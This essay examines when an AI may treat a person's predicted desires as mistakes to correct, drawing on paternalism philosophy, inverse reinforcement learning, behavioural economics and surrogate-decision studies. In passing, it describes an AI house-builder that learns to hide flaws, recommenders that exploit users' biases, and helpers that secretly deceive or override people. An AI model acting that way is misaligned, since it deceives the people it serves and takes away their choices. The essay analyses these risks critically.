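# When an AI may treat a person's predicted desires as malfunctions to correct

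## What it means to treat a desire as a malfunction

Any software that acts for a person has to guess what that person wants. A recommender system guesses from clicks, an assistant guesses from a typed request, and a more capable AI may forecast what someone will want next month or work out what they would want if they knew more. Sometimes the predicted desire looks like a *malfunction*, meaning a desire or choice that comes from a fault in belief, reasoning or mental health and not from what the person values. The AI then has to serve the desire or correct it. *Correction* covers anything that changes such a desire or stops it taking effect, from mentioning a fact to overriding a choice. The main difficulty is telling a malfunction from a value that merely looks odd to others.

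*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an essay on building AI to do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. In one simple example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks a helper for that box, but the helper knows the diamond is in box B.

Yudkowsky offers four explanations of why giving Fred box B looks like help and giving him box A does not. Fred would be disappointed when he opened box A. He would later wish he had taken box B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess about which one that was. If he had known the simple fact of which box held the diamond, he would have picked box B. All four explanations favor box B here, but they no longer agree in harder cases.

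The helper could also do something other than hand over box B. Yudkowsky lists several alternatives, which all start from the same judgement about Fred's mistake but treat him very differently. The helper could advise Fred to ask for B, or open both boxes so that he can look, and Fred would still decide. It could destroy box A with a flamethrower, which leaves him only one box to choose. It could secretly move the diamond into box A, which gets him the diamond but leaves him believing he is good at guessing. Or it could let him get it wrong in the hope that he takes more care with boxes in future. He would lose the diamond, and the outcome would be much worse if box A contained a bomb.

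In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has no false belief. He wants a banana and plans to get it with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought he would see and prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. The helper must predict a conclusion that Fred hasn't reached, which is less certain than knowing what is in a box. There is also some chance that Fred just likes building contraptions.

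Suppose Fred asks for a cigarette. He knows what cigarettes do to people, and he wishes he didn't want one (philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire). More information wouldn't change his choice, though he will probably regret it. A helper who hides the packet can claim to be serving Fred's wish not to want cigarettes, but is still denying him what he asked for.

Suppose Fred has felt low for two weeks and tells an assistant to withdraw him from a course he has spent two years on. He has all his facts right. He may feel differently in a month, or the low mood may have let him admit that he never liked the course. The assistant can't find out which is true by checking his facts.

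Finally, Fred rides a motorcycle without a helmet. He knows the accident figures, has thought the choice over, has never regretted it, and cares more about the wind in his hair than about the extra risk. None of the four complaints applies to him. If the helper still calls his desire a malfunction, the helper can only mean that it would not live that way.

### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

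In the cases of the boxes and the ropes, Fred is mistaken about means, or how to get something he wants. The motorcyclist's mistake, if it is one, is about ends, or what is worth wanting. David Hume denied that anyone can be mistaken about ends. According to his *Treatise of Human Nature* (reproduced by Hume Texts Online), a desire can be called unreasonable only if the person supposes that something exists when it doesn't, or chooses means that won't achieve the end. Otherwise no desire is contrary to reason, not even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Even in those two cases, Hume thought, the judgement is unreasonable and not the desire.

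Hume writes that he might want a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." An AI can easily test whether Fred's request for box A rests on a false belief by telling him where the diamond is. If he switches to box B, it did. If he still wants box A, he may like the box itself.

The test can fail, though. Yudkowsky also describes a Fred who refuses to consider that box B might hold the diamond or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and who would still be indignant on finding box A empty. A desire that survives correction may be a real value, or it may rest on a belief that evidence can't change, which is why delusions are hard cases.

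Whether to interfere is a separate question. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "weak" paternalists, who would stop people only from using means that defeat their own ends, from "strong" ones, who would also stop them from pursuing mistaken or irrational ends. Dworkin's example is a man who jumps out of a window. If he believes he will float gently to the ground, a weak paternalist may restrain him. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, a weak paternalist may not. Most people would probably grab him in both cases. Either they are not weak paternalists, or they don't believe anyone really values spontaneity in that way, which is itself a prediction about what he wants.

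*Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) argues that a person can be wrong about ends by their own standard. In its example, Mr. R., a 42-year-old rider, is paralysed from the neck down by a fall and days later asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He has no cognitive impairment, but two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death over life, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse the request on the grounds that Mr. R. is not himself. Ben-Moshe contrasts this with a physician who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's wishes because society thinks the religion mistaken. The intern appeals to the patient's own values, while the physician imposes other people's. Ben-Moshe thinks the intern's interference is easier to justify, especially if Mr. R. could come to agree with it on reflection. But if Mr. R. still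 prefers to die after discussing the matter over an extended period, Ben-Moshe thinks his doctors should concede that this may be what he values.

Ben-Moshe warns that a helper may project their own values onto someone and call those values the person's true self. That worry is serious here because the main evidence about Mr. R.'s true self is something he said before he had any experience of paralysis. People say many things over a lifetime, and a helper who has already decided to interfere can usually find an old remark that supports interfering.

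### From prediction to action

An AI helper relies on *predicted desires*, which are wants it attributes to a person. These come in three kinds. The AI may infer a desire from present behaviour, as when a woman opens job adverts every night and her assistant concludes that she wants to leave her job. It may forecast a desire, for instance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, whether or not he wants one now. Or it may work out an idealised desire, which the person would have under better conditions. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *normative extrapolated volition* illustrates this with a friend who asks for orange juice. The refrigerator has only lemonade, so the helper brings that, assuming the friend would ask for it if they knew there was no orange juice.

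The woman with the job adverts can confirm or deny the inference today, but nobody can check the prediction about the banana until tomorrow. The friend may never have thought of wanting lemonade, and the helper predicts that wish only after replacing one of the friend's beliefs with a better one. Correcting the friend in this way is harmless with lemonade, but the same page applies the method to someone who wants revenge on a family and would be dissuaded by a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Calling peace "what he wants" takes far more confidence in the prediction, and he might reasonably object.

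An AI that treats a predicted desire as a malfunction predicts what the person wants, judges whether that want expresses a value or an error, and then acts. Each step can go wrong even when the others go right. For example, a helper can be right about the diamond and about Fred's mistake, but still respond by using the flamethrower.

Existing systems can combine the steps. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents DAWN, a system that infers users' motivations from their ordinary interactions and generates actions from those motivations, end to end. *Behavior Latticing* also warns of paternalism and notes that AI outputs often sound authoritative in a way that hides subjective judgements. It suggests letting users edit the proposed outputs or supply an initial idea for the system to refine. That would help, because users who see a proposal before it takes effect can say that the judgement behind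 it is wrong.

### Autonomy, and Mill's bridge

The usual reason for leaving people's desires alone is autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own values and decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act as one wishes, from autonomy, which concerns whether those wishes are one's own. A smoker whom nobody stops is free to smoke, but she may lack autonomy about smoking while having it in the rest of her life. Theories of autonomy commonly require competence (rational thought, some self-control, and no debilitating illness or systematic self-deception) and authenticity, meaning that the desires are the person's own, though the theories disagree about what that involves. Medicine uses a narrower test, decision-making capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision.

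The same entry distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody has. Only basic autonomy can work as a barrier to interference. Everyone deceives themselves about something, so an AI that required ideal autonomy would have grounds for correcting everyone.

Dworkin's entry on paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it does so without their consent, and the person doing it acts only because they believe it will benefit the other. Telling Fred where the diamond is doesn't interfere with his liberty or autonomy. Burning box A meets all three conditions. The secret swap is less clear, because Fred can't consent to something he doesn't know about, but whether it interferes with him seems to depend on whether he has a right to learn that he guessed wrong.

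The best-known example in this debate comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill says that someone who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, and has no time to warn him, may pull him back. He thinks this barely infringes the man's liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river." The bystander predicts a stranger's desire, judges that the stranger's behaviour doesn't fit it, and acts on that judgment.

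Later philosophers used the bridge to define two positions. A soft paternalist would hold the man back only long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the soft view as allowing interference only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, quoted by Ben-Moshe, lists compulsion, misinformation, excitement, clouded judgement and immature or defective reasoning among the things that make a choice less voluntary.

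Soft paternalism clearly covers Fred's guess about the boxes and excludes the motorcyclist. The cigarette and the bleak fortnight fall in between, because it is unclear how strong a craving must be to count as compulsion, or how low a mood must be to cloud judgement. One argument for brief interference in such cases is that people would agree to it in advance. Dworkin suggests that since we know we are subject to depression, we might all accept short-term interventions against suicide to find out whether depression is involved. Ben-Moshe would extend soft paternalism to choices that fall short of a person's own deeper values, and so to Mr. R. This version seems too broad for an AI to rely on. Soft paternalism reassures people because a competent, informed "no" ends the matter, but on the broader version it doesn't, at least not immediately. Ben-Moshe himself concedes that the risks of the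 practice may outweigh its benefits.

People often leave out the second half of Mill's passage. There he says that when harm is only a danger and not a certainty, nobody but the person can judge whether the motive is worth the risk, so others should warn him and not stop him by force. He makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. An AI's forecasts about people's lives are nearly always of dangers rather than certainties, so by Mill's rule it should mostly give warnings.

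### Two ways to be wrong

An AI can mistakenly correct a desire that reflects what a person really values, or help satisfy one that is a malfunction, so neither correcting desires nor serving them is a safe default.

Arneson gives two arguments against correcting people for their own good. A policy of permitting it may do more harm than good in the long run, and it may violate a right to autonomy whatever its results. Dworkin adds that if making one's own decisions is part of a good life, interference destroys some of the good it was meant to protect. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for users' well-being, points out that heavy-handed guidance can also backfire by provoking resistance and lowering engagement. Scale makes these problems worse. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of more than a billion monthly users for standalone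 AI systems. At that scale, misjudging one user in a thousand would mean misjudging a million people.

Doing whatever people ask can also harm them. Yudkowsky accepts a strict rule that friends should defer to Fred once he has heard their argument and still disagrees, because humans are bad at predicting each other's deeper wishes and too fond of meddling. But he doesn't think a genie would help Fred if it explained why his wish was dangerous and then, when Fred angrily ordered it to stop talking back, granted the wish and killed him. *Position* makes the milder criticism that many current assistants treat respect for autonomy as little more than following the prompt. It argues that unfettered, self-interested choice doesn't necessarily make people better off, and cites research linking self-focused attention to depression and anxiety. That evidence is indirect, since it doesn't show that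 people do better when an assistant steers them.

Asking the user beforehand is one way to lower both risks. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish goals that someone else sets for a user from guidance the user has authorised to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals. If Fred told his assistant on Monday to refuse him cigarettes on Friday, Friday's refusal is much easier to defend, though he may still change his mind in between. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI may resist Fred's requests if he never gave such an instruction.

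The model spec (a written statement of how an AI should behave) in *SIGMA* (2026) includes a clause that has the AI make clear any risks the person may not have considered and then respect their choice. The stated reason is that the person has to live with the consequences, and the spec also treats needless gatekeeping as a real harm to the people the AI serves. This is close to Mill's rule for uncertain dangers, and it works well for Fred's boxes. The AI would tell him about box B, then give him whichever box he asks for. The clause is much harder to apply to someone who hears the warning but can't take it in, which is the person Mill's exception was for.

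## Why behaviour alone cannot show which choices are mistakes

An AI usually learns about a person by watching what they do. But very different combinations of wants and errors can produce exactly the same behaviour, and watching for longer doesn't show which combination is right.

### From choices to wants

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the standard method for inferring what someone wants from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to how much an agent values each outcome, and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The inverse version starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method's success with self-driving cars, where engineers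 infer rewards from how expert drivers behave and use them to guide vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings.

People don't always pick what they like best, so most versions of the method allow for some noise. The usual noisy-choice model is:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The probability that a person takes an action is proportional to the exponential of the action's value multiplied by β (beta), which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Someone with a β of zero chooses at random, and someone with a very large β almost always chooses the best option. Chatbot developers use the same model when they train on people's ratings of answers. They normally treat β as one fixed number, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

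Suppose an assistant observes that Fred smokes on 73% of his coffee breaks. If his only options are smoking and not smoking, then under the model the odds of smoking equal exp(β × (value of smoking − value of not smoking)). Fred's odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, which is roughly exp(1), so β times the difference in value is about 1.

The assistant can infer only that product from Fred's record. He may like smoking only slightly (a difference of 0.1) and choose very reliably (a β of 10). He may love it (a difference of 10) but choose so erratically (a β of 0.1) that he often goes without. Or he may dislike it (a difference of −1) and tend to pick what he likes less (a β of −1). All three predict that he smokes 73% of the time, but they call for different treatment. If the assistant hides his cigarettes, Fred loses almost nothing if he barely likes smoking, loses a major pleasure if he loves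 it, and benefits if he dislikes it.

A negative β sounds far-fetched, and most models rule it out, but habit can produce the same choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) adds a "default" to the model, a pull towards one option that has nothing to do with its value. The logarithm of the odds is then the default plus β times the value difference. If Fred dislikes smoking by 1, has an ordinary β of 1, and habit adds 2, the total is again 1 and he still smokes on 73% of his breaks. Xing proves that if defaults are unrestricted, any set of values fits the choices. Observing another thousand coffee breaks would therefore give the assistant a more exact percentage, but would not show whether Fred smokes because he likes it or despite disliking it.

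This would matter less if Fred had the same β for every choice, because the same factor would then scale all his values without changing their order. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model travel decisions, also describes this harmless kind of rescaling. But people are better at some choices than others. Building on an example of Xing's, suppose people pick A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but pick B over C 88% of the time because the difference between B and C is easy to see. People usually pick A over either alternative, yet a method that assumes one fixed β ranks B first, because B's large lead over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

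Other kinds of observation can help a little. Xing reanalysed data from 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest, so their speed gave some indication of the size of the gap, while a single choice gave almost none. An assistant could also time Fred, but the experimenters had set the correct answer for each pair of bars, and nobody can do that for Fred's choice to smoke. If he reaches for the packet quickly, he may love smoking or just be in the habit.

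### Any behaviour fits any values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem goes well beyond the noisy-choice model. It describes a person as a reward function and a *planner*, the process, rational or flawed, that turns the reward function into behaviour. All of the person's biases, bad habits and lapses of attention belong to the planner. The AI sees only the resulting *policy*, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. To find out which of Fred's choices are mistakes, the AI has to split his policy into a planner and a reward function.

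They then suppose that the AI already knows Fred's whole policy, which makes its task as easy as possible. It can predict everything Fred will ever do, so it has nothing left to learn from watching him. They prove that even then, there is more than one way to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. For any reward function, even one on which Fred hates everything he does, there is a planner that turns it into Fred's actual behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless. They call the proof trivial, and it is, but it means that Fred's behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

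The AI can't guarantee a small loss by being cautious either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the AI does for Fred, he could have a reward function for which the AI's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

This alone is not very worrying. Endless silly theories fit any set of data, and scientists deal with this by preferring simple ones. That preference seems likely to rule out a planner that ignores what Fred wants.

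### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that together generate Fred's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a bare description of what he does. Some absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that:

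| What Fred values | How he chooses | What follows about his mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every outcome scores zero) | He does what he does, whatever the scores | He has no wants, so he makes no mistakes |
| Exactly what he does (1 for each thing he does, 0 for anything else) | He takes the highest score | He is never wrong |
| Anything but what he does (−1 for each thing he does, 0 for anything else) | He takes the lowest score | He is always wrong |

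Each row needs only the description of Fred's behaviour and a few extra lines of code. An AI that accepted the middle row would never correct Fred, and one that accepted the bottom row would try to correct everything he did.

A realistic account of Fred is longer because it has to include how strongly each bias affects him in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of someone's behaviour doesn't supply figures like these, so a preference for short explanations favours the table over the realistic account.

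This last step is weaker than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their argument about the length of the realistic account is mostly qualitative, and they state the claim as a conjecture. It also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true account of Fred is one character long. But a related result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both halves of the true account gives a Fred who hates everything he really loves and whose planner aims for the worst outcome instead of the best. This reversed account predicts the same behaviour and is about as long as the original, so an AI can't use simplicity even to determine whether Fred wants something or wants to avoid it.

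They also consider some fixes, such as counting a program's running time as well as its length, or requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. They think similar tricks defeat these too.

### Assumptions that the data can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs *normative assumptions* about what people value or what counts as rational, which nobody can deduce from observation. They see this as a case of Hume's point that no one can get from what *is* (Fred's behaviour) to what *ought to be* (his reward function) without adding an assumption. They don't think the situation is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

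Looking inside a person's head might reveal motives that their behaviour doesn't. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as though his is stronger. She calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his confidence that he will win, and call to flatter him by losing. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the variable labelled "cards" really stood for the cards. Nobody has a labelled copy of the code for a human brain, so brain data would need interpreting too.

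The choice of assumptions also affects what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they like the product. Under different assumptions, the people's values haven't changed and the adverts have led them to make a mistake. That seems the better description. But in their formalism, an AI that fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding that person's values, because the mathematics has no neutral starting point. They point out the unpleasant consequence that an AI that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They add that their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas like self-determination, which most people would use to object.

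### When the AI assumes that people are competent

Designers often make normative assumptions without noticing, and the most common is that the person knows what they are doing. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, treats a person and an AI as partners in a game where the AI has to work out the person's reward function. Armstrong notes in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an essay on inferring what people want, that this method models the person as knowing their true reward function and trying to maximise it.

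Suppose a woman wants to solve a hard mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint, which the AI could give her. Even if the AI knows she can't solve the puzzle alone, the method has it interpret her actions as if she were playing the game as well as possible. An ideal player who wanted the solution would have found it, so when she gives up, the AI concludes that she didn't want to solve it. If giving a hint carries any penalty for the AI, it never gives one, and each time she gives up it becomes more confident that she doesn't care.

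The same assumption can reward deception. For example, an AI that builds houses might be able to build a flawless one 80% of the time but hide flaws every time. A real buyer doesn't see the hidden flaws and approves a house that an ideal player would reject. The AI then learns that people enjoy having flaws hidden from them.

So assuming that people are competent isn't a neutral way to respect their choices. Here, it led the AI to mistake a malfunction (she couldn't find the answer) for a value (she didn't want it). The AI could avoid this error by using what it already knows about her abilities, but then it would again have to judge which of her apparent failures are real and which are choices.

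### Where the assumptions might come from

Armstrong suggests letting people decide which of their tendencies are biases. *Learning (meta-)preferences* starts from the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals and corrects them with a bias term, which includes only what the person, at some level, regards as a bias. The proposal relies on *meta-preferences*, which are second-order desires plus wishes about how one makes decisions, such as wanting not to procrastinate. An AI following it would not correct the motorcyclist who likes riding without a helmet and is happy to like it.

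People's meta-preferences can conflict too. Most people would agree that their choice between apple pie and blueberry pie shouldn't change when they learn that there is also cherry. But the same people may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy, and that choice depends on which other slices are available. They would probably stand by it. Armstrong resolves this by adding a higher-level preference about when to follow the rule that extra options shouldn't matter, and he lets higher levels overrule lower ones.

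A harder problem is that people's judgements about their own biases aren't very stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people rate their own values differently when the questions come in a different order, and that they fail to notice some of their biases. In one study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI that chooses the questions can therefore influence which desires Fred rejects. Armstrong suggests using only data that the AI can't affect, such as the past year's behaviour. But he acknowledges that the problem returns if the AI asks what Fred *would* have endorsed during that year.

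Fred's saying "I wish I didn't smoke" is also behaviour. He may mean it, or he may be saying what he thinks his doctor wants to hear. Believing him is itself a normative assumption, and his smoking doesn't prove it. It is still a fairly good assumption, and it is hard to see how anyone could do without it.

An AI could also get normative assumptions from the way humans read one another. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example of someone who is red in the face and shouting insults. Almost everyone would judge that this person is angry and that this is a bad thing. Gorman and Armstrong compare normative assumptions to the labelled examples people supply when training a machine, and they think writing out every assumption by hand would take far too long. An AI could instead learn them from many human judgements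 about what people want and when they are making mistakes.

Training an AI on human judgements of what counts as a mistake probably works well for shouting and for Fred's boxes. It is less convincing where human judges disagree or share a prejudice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1984 in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. An AI trained on either group would learn that group's idea of a mistake. Even complete agreement about Fred shows only that people interpret his behaviour in the same way, and most people might wrongly think that the motorcyclist is foolish.

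Gorman and Armstrong say that stated preferences don't explain behaviour well, because people often don't say what they really want. Netflix first relied on customers' ratings of films, then found their viewing habits more useful for its business. But behaviour can also mislead. Gorman and Armstrong describe a study of "negative engagement", where users clicked more because they had trouble finding what they were looking for. A system built to increase clicks would have made this worse. When Fred says one thing and does another, neither his words nor his behaviour necessarily shows what he wants, and *Learning (meta-)preferences* points out that nothing in the design of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning favours one over the other.

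Fred's own judgement seems the best of these sources to start with, mainly because the others let someone else decide what he values. His judgement is unstable, which is a reason to ask him more than once, in different moods and with different wording, and to give less weight to answers that change.

### The same dispute in economics

Economists long measured people's welfare by how far people got what they preferred, and they inferred those preferences from choices. Then experiments showed that choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. In one, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers choosing a free snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were hungrier.

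Many behavioural economists responded with what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls *preference purification*. They treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if they hadn't made those mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", describe bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

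Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Purifying someone's preferences then means working out what the inner agent wants, but psychologists have found no such agent. The mug experiment shows that people are inconsistent, but not whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

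"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes an ordinary man called Joe, who tends to take whichever food is at the front of a cafeteria counter. The paper then introduces a "SuperReasoner" with Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limits of attention, knowledge, intelligence or willpower. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cream cake and how the fruit would benefit his health. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So even a Joe with flawless reasoning might have no fixed preference for an AI to discover.

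They accept that some choices are plain mistakes. Energy companies sometimes sell an identical product at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. The prices give an objective ranking, since hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same electricity. Picking a more expensive option is therefore like Fred choosing the wrong box. Joe's choice of cake is different because there is no objective ranking to check it against.

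Hausman replied that none of this requires an inner agent. He thinks that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, these ordinary facts are enough to show that he would rather have the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe may also care about small pleasures and about being spontaneous. He regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which of these is his true self doesn't help, they argue, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked. This is a problem for Armstrong's meta-preferences too.

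Defenders of purification can also avoid the doubtful psychology of a hidden reasoner by defining a purified preference as whatever the person would prefer if their attitudes were consistent. But there is usually more than one way to become consistent. Someone who asks more to sell a mug than they would pay to buy it could settle on either price. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel are more cautious. They discard choices people made while unable to attend to or process the information properly, and accept that the answer is ambiguous where the remaining choices still conflict.

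The dispute continues, and Sugden has since defended the charge that most of the field relies on an inner rational agent with no basis in psychology. Bernheim, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, concedes that a reader could think the field has become "a bit of free for all". *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts the rival approaches by the assumptions they use to infer welfare from behaviour. Some assume that people's real preferences don't depend on context, and others assume consumer sovereignty, roughly the idea that consumers are the authority on their own good. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

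Hausman's evidence about Joe still seems to have some value. Infante and colleagues argue that there is no general reason to expect a stable preference beneath inconsistent ones, but stable preferences may still exist in particular cases. If Joe prefers the fruit both in the cafeteria and in front of the mirror, yet takes the cake, an AI has decent grounds for calling his choice a mistake. If his preference changes with the setting, the AI should not try to correct his choice.

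### Recent attempts to learn wants and errors together

Research from 2025 and 2026 makes progress mostly by assuming that one part of the problem is already known. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer what a driver fails to notice. In their simplest simulation, a car has to reach a goal without hitting cones or parked cars, and patches of ice can make it slip sideways. A driver who tends to overlook ice will drive straight over it, so an observer might conclude that the driver likes ice.

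Banerjee and colleagues tested that explanation by letting standard inverse reinforcement learning add a bonus for driving on ice. The resulting model fitted the driver's behaviour badly. The original driver visited two ice patches about equally often, while the modelled driver mostly avoided one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Here, behaviour did help to distinguish an error from a want. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Banerjee and colleagues had specified everything else that the driver valued and had allowed only a few kinds of explanation.

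Their own method also assumes the driver's wants are known, and it works from a fixed list of possible biases. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well. It did worse with the tendency to ignore parked cars, which could do more damage. That bias is harder to recover because any driver who plans ahead has strong reasons to notice a parked car, so the bias rarely shows. They then scaled the method up to 215 simulated drivers in realistic traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. They haven't yet tried it on human behaviour.

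*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want, as Fred is with his ropes and sticks. It assumes that the person improves over time, so that either their average shortfall shrinks towards zero or their choices settle into the best noisy pattern. Under these assumptions, it proves that some methods recover the person's preferences and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The assumption of improvement fits someone learning to cook much better than it fits a man who has smoked for twenty years, because a method that relies on errors fading will eventually count his smoking as something he wants.

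*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes lowering β for choices where bias is likely, so that an AI learns less from them. This is sensible, but the AI needs information beyond the choices themselves to identify where bias is likely. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) treats a person's actions as signs of their goals without assuming that the actions are attempts to achieve those goals, so its method can learn from both gestures and clumsy attempts. The method scored close to the maximum on an existing benchmark of flawed behaviour. As with other supervised learning, however, someone has to label the training examples with the correct goals, which is possible for a robot picking up blocks but much harder for Joe and the cake.

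Even exact results depend on outside information of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that an analyst can identify the reward function exactly if they already know some way of behaving that has zero expected reward in every situation. An analyst can't learn what that would be for Fred by watching his coffee breaks.

An AI that did learn people's errors could also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender designed to get users to watch each video to the end. Half of each video's features relate to what users value and half to tricks that work on them, such as cliffhangers. A recommender with full information about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off than if they had done something else. One that picked the best video for each user got them to finish only 46% but left them better off.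 Among the recommenders designed to maximise finished videos, the one that started with information only about users' values did the least harm. Gorman and Armstrong chose the formula that makes a mediocre video a waste of time, so the simulation illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it. They recommend teaching an AI people's values directly instead of having it learn their biases and infer their values from those.

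## Predicting later desires and choosing which self to serve

An AI that can't tell which of a person's choices are mistakes may still be able to predict what the person will choose. The best evidence on how accurate such predictions are comes from medicine. When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors usually ask a surrogate, either a relative or someone the patient named earlier, to decide as the patient would have. Researchers have tested how often surrogates correctly predict what the patient would choose.

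### How well anyone predicts what a patient wants

David Shalowitz and his colleagues systematically reviewed 16 of these tests in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). In each test, patients responded to hypothetical scenarios, and surrogates independently guessed their answers. In one scenario, patients imagined being in a coma after a stroke, with little chance of waking, and said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time on such yes-or-no questions. Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either.

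Surrogates were less accurate about treatment after dementia, when patients most need them. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, which breaks down the review's figure, they were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current health but only 58% of the time about treatment after dementia. A later review of dementia scenarios, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%. At least one study in that review found that surrogates guessed better if they had discussed the patient's preferences.

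Percentages like these can overstate a guesser's skill. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, a study of 200 pairs of patients and surrogates, surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so someone who answered yes for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused. Statisticians correct for this with kappa, a measure that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.18 for this question and slightly below zero for another.

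If surrogates mostly know what people in general want, a simple rule should do as well as they do. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried one. Their rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise doesn't want it. The rule contains no information about the individual, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, against 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. (Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

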